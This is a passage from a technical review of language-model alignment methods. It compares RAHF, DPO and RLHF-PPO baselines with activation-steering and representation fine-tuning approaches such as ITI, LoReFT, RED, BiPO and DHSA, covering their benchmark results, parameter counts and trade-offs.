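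DPO also moved relative to LoRRA, from almost 18 points behind in the first version to 1.27 points ahead on MT-Bench in the final version. A method that uses preference labels should not normally lose so heavily to one that ignores them, so I suspect the first version's DPO run was poorly tuned or badly suited to that data.

### How good was the RLHF-PPO baseline?

The 44.69% win rate is probably not a fair measure of RLHF-PPO. Plain supervised training on the preferred half of the data scores almost 29 points higher, and reinforcement learning should not fall that far behind if the reward model had learned anything useful.

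The problem seems to be in how the trained model writes responses, rather than a general loss of ability. Its average on the six benchmarks is higher than that of the model from supervised training, and its TruthfulQA score is 5.5 points higher than the starting model's.

One possible cause is the starting point. Supervised training trains the model directly on UltraFeedback's responses, some of which came from much stronger models, and DPO starts from a model that has already had this training. PPO learns only from the model's own responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues describe all their models as initialised from the one tuned on Helpful and Harmless dialogues. If PPO started there, it had to learn UltraFeedback's fuller style by trial and error, and the comparison partly reflects the different starting points. Running PPO from the same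 preferred-response model as DPO would test this explanation.

There is no general theoretical reason to expect RLHF-PPO to trail DPO by 39 points on the same preference data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on the setting, and that RLHF sometimes needs fewer samples. The gap therefore more likely reflects the implementation than the algorithm. RAHF's 88% human win rate over RLHF-PPO shows little more than that it beats this particular run, so the comparison with DPO is more reliable.

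### Missing comparisons

The most useful missing experiment would add the same difference vectors at test time, without training an adapter. During generation, one could run the text so far through both stage-one conditions, subtract the activations, and add α times the difference to the starting model's activations before that model picks the next token. This would take roughly three model runs per token, which is feasible for an experiment.

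The result would show what the adapter contributes. RAHF may make the same trade-off as LoRRA, which saved computation but lost some of the contrast vector's accuracy. Or the adapter may do better than the raw vectors, because it is too small to copy the quirks of each example and has to learn what the examples share. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with both possibilities. A second arm could average the difference vectors into one fixed steering vector, which would show whether preference needs a shift that varies with the input.

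The main experiments also don't vary the number of wrong labels, although one of the paper's aims was to protect the model from them. A direct test would have been to flip the labels on 10% or 20% of the preference pairs and retrain RAHF and DPO.

Besides LLaMA-2, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, using only the Dual variant, and submitted it to the public AlpacaEval leaderboard (*Add Mistral-7B+RAHF-DUAL+LoRA to AlpacaEval*). This makes it less likely that RAHF works only on one model family. All the models have about 7 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether RAHF works on larger ones, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

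The RAHF researchers asked a colleague who didn't know the method to install and run their code, and the colleague got almost identical results. That is a good check that the code works, but it can't reveal a weak baseline or an unlucky choice of test. No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, nor any later paper that uses RAHF as a baseline. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, cite RAHF as related work but compare their method with DPO and with BiPO and LoReFT, which learn interventions on activations. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), whose method also edits activations using preference data, reports comparisons with DPO, with sampling several answers and keeping the best, and with two other test-time methods.

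## Trained weights, test-time steering and ReFT compared

RAHF's trained weights and test-time steering are more alike than they sound, because weights affect the output only through the activations they produce. One can even write some steering vectors into the weights without training.

### Writing a steering vector into the weights

ITI's shift at a given layer is the same for every token of every text. Li and colleagues therefore add up the chosen heads' contributions once and store the total as the bias of the layer's attention output, with the same symbols as in the steering formula:

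$$\text{Bias}_l = \alpha \sum_{h} Q_h\,(\sigma_h\,\theta_h)$$

A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output. The edited model behaves like the steered one, runs in ordinary software and needs almost no extra computation per token. Li and colleagues published a LLaMA-2 7B model with the edit built in. Finding the heads and directions took as few as 40 labelled examples.

This doesn't work for RAHF, because its difference vector takes a new value at every token and a bias can hold only one. One could compute the difference afresh during generation (the test-time experiment missing from the RAHF paper), at the cost of extra model runs for every token. The alternative is to train something that predicts the shift from the activations the model already has, and this is the LoRA adapter's job. For a frozen weight matrix W and adapter matrices B and A,

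$$(W + BA)\,h = Wh + B(Ah)$$

so the shift, B(Ah), changes with the activation h. After one merges BA into W, the model runs at its original speed.

Merging also fixes the intervention strength. RAHF's adapter is trained to produce five times the difference vector, and after merging, a user who prefers three times has no setting to change. If the adapter stays separate, multiplying BA by 0.6 should shrink the shift in proportion, but only roughly, because the adapter was fitted to one strength.

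| | ITI | Contrast vector at test time | RAHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the change sits | Activations, or bias terms | Activations | Adapter, or merged weights |
| Varies with the input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extra cost per generated token | Almost none | At least two more model runs | None after merging |
| Set-up | Probes and averages from labelled examples | A pair of prompts | Preference training of one or two whole models, then an adapter |
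| Changing the strength | Change α | Change α | Retrain, or rescale a separate adapter |
| Removing it | Drop the vector | Drop the vector | Drop the adapter, or restore the original weights |

RAHF requires a lot of training up front but saves compute on every token generated afterwards. This suits a model that will answer millions of queries, but makes little sense for someone who only wants to try out a behaviour briefly.

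### ReFT learns an edit and leaves it in the activations

Zhengxuan Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, took a different route. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) freezes all the model's weights and trains a small function that overwrites activations at chosen layers and token positions. Its main version, LoReFT (Low-rank Linear Subspace ReFT), uses

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

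where:

- h is the model's activation, a vector of d numbers, and Φ(h) is the edited activation that replaces it;
- R is an r × d matrix whose rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so that Rh gives the position of h along r chosen directions;
- W is another r × d matrix (not one of the model's own weight matrices) and b is a vector of r numbers, and together they compute where h should be along those directions;
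- R^⊤, the transpose of R, turns the r corrections back into a vector of d numbers;
- r, the rank, is much smaller than d.

Training adjusts R, W and b. For example, suppose h = (1.0, 0.5) and R is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The current position along R is Rh = 1.0. If W = (1, 1) and b = 0.5, the desired position is Wh + b = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, so the edit moves h by 1.0 along R, to (1.6, 1.3), and leaves the part of h at right angles to R unchanged.

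LoReFT's formula comes from interpretability research. To test whether a set of directions carries a concept, researchers run two texts through the model and copy the second text's hidden-state values along those directions into the first run. LoReFT does the same edit but replaces the second text's values with the learned Wh + b.

The training objective is ordinary supervised learning. For a prompt x and a response y of m tokens, LoReFT minimises

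$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\Phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where p_Φ is the probability that the edited model gives to each token after the ones before it. Nothing in the loss specifies what the activations should be. RAHF does the reverse on both counts: its adapter trains towards target activations and stores the result in weights, while LoReFT trains on output text and keeps the result as an edit to activations. *ReFT* accordingly classes LoRRA, the source of RAHF's last stage, with methods that tune weights.

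LoReFT can't be merged into the model's weights as a LoRA adapter can. It edits the residual stream, which has no weight matrix of its own to absorb the edit, and it edits only some tokens, whereas weights apply to all of them. It adds little inference time, though, because it edits only the first and last few tokens of the prompt. The model processes these once and stores the results, so generation requires no further edits. With rank-8 edits at ten layers on the last prompt token, generating 256 tokens took about 0.05 seconds longer.

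### How few parameters an edit needs

Each LoReFT edit has 2rd + r parameters, or 32,772 at rank 4 in a model with d = 4,096. *ReFT* reports using 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) cites earlier evidence that ReFT is often effective from rank 4 upwards. A rank-4 edit is still about eight times the size of a steering vector, which has about d parameters.

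One of ReFT's experiments used the same base model, dataset and test as RAHF's final version: LLaMA-2 7B, UltraFeedback and the original AlpacaEval.

| Method | Parameters trained (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 80.93 |
| LoRA | 0.1245 | 81.48 |
| RED | 0.0039 | 81.69 |
| LoReFT | 0.0039 | 85.60 |
| LoReFT, 1,000 examples | 0.0039 | 81.91 |

The run on 1,000 examples took 18 minutes on one GPU. RAHF's 87.44% (SCIT) and 86.98% (Dual) are slightly higher than LoReFT's best result, but differences of less than two points between the papers are not meaningful. Supervised training on preferred responses scored 73.48% in the RAHF paper, while full supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback scored 80.93% in the ReFT paper. The RAHF run started from a differently tuned model and used only part of the data, and such details evidently change scores by more than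 the gap between RAHF and LoReFT.

The parameter counts can also mislead both for and against RAHF. A rank-8 adapter on two attention matrices at six layers, the arrangement Zou and colleagues describe for LoRRA, has about 0.79 million parameters, only three times LoReFT's 0.26 million. But RAHF first updates all 6.7 billion weights of at least one model to get its training targets.

LoReFT is weaker on long answers. On eight commonsense tasks with short answers, it raised LLaMA-7B's average accuracy to 80.2%, against 74.7% for LoRA. On arithmetic problems that need written working, it reached 42.6%, against 46.9% for LoRA. *ReFT* attributes this to an edit to the prompt having less effect as the answer grows, much as the instruction's influence fades in RAHF-Dual. That can't fully explain the result, because a single rank-1 edit at the last prompt token could make LLaMA-7B recite 2,048 tokens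 of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Such an edit could reproduce only 128 random tokens, so it probably triggered text that the model had mostly memorised. The model has no memorised text to draw on in this way when it works through an unfamiliar problem.

### RED and the value of input-dependence

RED (Representation EDiting) comes from the ten researchers who wrote the RAHF paper, in a different order. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, learn two vectors per layer, one that multiplies the output of the feed-forward part and one that they add to it:

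$$h_2 = l_{\text{scaling}} \odot h_1 + l_{\text{bias}}$$

Here h₁ is the original output, h₂ is the edited one, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors element by element. The scaling vector starts as all ones and the bias vector as all zeros, so at first the edit does nothing. For LLaMA-2 7B, RED trains 0.26 million parameters, 32 times fewer than the LoRA baseline. Its AlpacaEval score is less than one point above those of LoRA and full fine-tuning, a gap too small to rank the three methods. Unlike LoReFT, RED edits every token, including generated ones. In principle, one could fold both vectors into the feed-forward part's last matrix and bias, which would remove the extra computation.

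RED's bias vectors contribute more to its performance than its scaling vectors. On three language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, removing the scaling vectors lowered the average score from 82.4 to 81.1, while removing the bias vectors lowered it to 70.0. RED without scaling is a learned steering vector at each layer, so a constant shift nearly matches full RED on these tasks.

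On arithmetic, however, *ReFT* found that replacing LoReFT's input-dependent edit with a constant vector lowered accuracy from 42.6% to 31.3% for LLaMA-7B and from 49.6% to 39.5% for the 13B model. This experiment differs from the previous one in model, task and which tokens are edited, but together they suggest that harder generation benefits from a shift that varies with the input. This indirectly supports RAHF's use of a new difference vector for each token, although neither experiment involves preference pairs.

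### Learning test-time edits from preference pairs

ReFT and RED learn from examples of good text. Other methods learn from preference pairs, as RAHF does, but change the activations rather than the weights. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which trains a steering vector with an objective like DPO's. Adding the vector should make the target response more likely relative to its opposite, and subtracting it should do the reverse. The user can then choose the direction and strength of the steering. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) suggests that BiPO may fail to change behaviour drastically, because its objective keeps the preferred response's probability close to the original model's. It also cites evidence that BiPO works less well on production-sized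 models. RE-Control (2024) treats the activations as the changing state of a system and tries to control them during generation.

Direct Hidden-State Alignment (DHSA) uses far fewer parameters than RAHF. Zhang and colleagues first switch off attention heads one at a time and measure how much this changes the model's preference for the target behaviour. They then train edits at four or eight of these heads, using a DPO-style loss that compares the edited model with the unedited model. Each edit is either a constant vector or a low-rank function of the head's output. The smallest version has 256 parameters (four heads with 64 numbers each) and the largest has 16,384.

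They tested DHSA on ConFiQA, where the model should answer from a supplied passage even if it contradicts what the model learned in training, and on TL;DR, where another language model compares its summaries of forum posts with human-written ones. Some of the results, in per cent, are:

| Method | ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B: answer appears | ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B: exact answer | TL;DR wins, GPT-J | TL;DR wins, LION |
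|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.42 | 3.71 | 44.43 | 71.39 |
| DPO | 88.92 | 43.99 | 62.11 | 84.67 |
| BiPO | 81.98 | 70.80 | 51.86 | 78.03 |
| LoReFT | 82.96 | 52.05 | 47.07 | 67.48 |
| DHSA, all tokens | 81.93 | 0.00 | 61.72 | 79.10 |
| DHSA, prompt only | 82.52 | 64.65 | 52.83 | 82.81 |

Zhang and colleagues call these results competitive with DPO, which is fair if one picks the better DHSA variant for each model. Editing all tokens nearly matches DPO on GPT-J, while editing only the prompt comes closer to DPO on LION, a tuned version of Llama-3-8B. On ConFiQA, the all-token version's responses usually include the right answer but never give it on its own, so a score based on whether the answer appears anywhere in the text doesn't reflect a large change in style.

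The comparison with DPO is also loose, because the DPO models were existing public releases and Zhang and colleagues did not match their training data or compute. For the summaries, they trained edits at 16 heads and kept eight after people reviewed sample outputs, so the final parameter count leaves out much of the work. The clearest practical result may be that the two methods work together. An edit trained on the starting GPT-J model raised the DPO model's win rate from 62.11% to 68.55% without further training.

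### When a weight update equals an activation shift

For a single matrix, changing the weights is exactly the same as shifting the output, since (W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask how far this extends to a whole transformer layer. Its feed-forward part, in most modern models, computes

$$\text{GLU}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$$

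where W_g, W_u and W_d are weight matrices and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. To first order (ignoring products of small changes), a change to W_g affects the output in the same way as a shift in the input h, with ΔW_g h taking the place of W_g Δh. The same goes for W_u. Changing W_d adds one more term, (ΔW_d)m, which a shift before the feed-forward part can't account for but a shift after it can.

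Adila and colleagues therefore steer after the whole layer, once the model has added the feed-forward output back to the residual stream, which also covers changes in attention. In their measurements, the feed-forward output made up only 40% to 70% of the layer's total output by size, so steering it alone would miss much of what the layer produces.

The equivalence fails in two ways. First, it requires small changes, and RAHF multiplies its difference vector by five, which may be too large. Second, it fails even for small changes because a layer's output is a sum, x + F(x), where x is what the residual stream already held and F(x) is what the feed-forward part adds. Tuning the last feed-forward matrix changes F(x) but not x, while a linear edit after the layer acts on the sum and can't treat them separately. Using both kinds of change allows almost any linear combination of x and F(x).

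Adila and colleagues trained a rank-8 edit after every layer, for every token. Across six benchmarks, its average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% of the parameters. They say that it consistently beats LoRA, but Qwen 3 4B is an exception in their table, with LoRA averaging 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the edit 0.9 below. In a test of open-ended answers with Llama 3.1 8B, the edit won 11.34% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, full fine-tuning won 11.49% and the better LoRA run won 10.52%. Each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the test doesn't show which method is better.

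Training a LoRA adapter and an activation edit together gave little benefit at first, because both learned much the same change. Adila and colleagues then forced the edit's output to be perpendicular to the adapter's. They report gains of up to 3.8% over either method alone. That figure appears to come from Llama-3.2-1B on the reading test BoolQ, where the combination scores 88.5% and a rank-8 LoRA adapter scores 84.7%. But a rank-16 adapter, with slightly more parameters than the combination, scores 88.4%. Across all nine comparisons with rank-16 LoRA, the combination scores higher in five, by at most 0.6 points, and lower in one, by 5.0. Using both does have a theoretical advantage, but most of the 3.8% gain seems to come from having more parameters.

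### Choosing between them

These results give little reason to choose between weights and activations on accuracy, so practical needs matter more. A developer who serves one model to everyone is probably better off merging the change into the weights, which adds no computation per token and needs no access to activations at run time. A developer who wants many behaviours from one base model would do better to keep small edits separate and load the right one for each request. If users need to adjust the strength themselves, a steering vector is the simplest choice.

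Easy removal is a drawback for safety edits, since anyone who controls the software can switch them off. Merging an edit into the weights gives only modest protection, because anyone who can download the original weights can use those instead.

The choice of training signal is separate from the choice of what to train. RAHF's loss needs only a trainable component that changes the activations, so one could train a LoReFT-style edit on RAHF's targets and get a version that users can switch off. One can also train a LoRA adapter on preference pairs with DPO, without using difference vectors. Mergeable weights are therefore not a reason to choose RAHF over DPO, which can also produce them and has a simpler set-up. The case for RAHF depends on whether its activation targets teach the model something better than DPO does.
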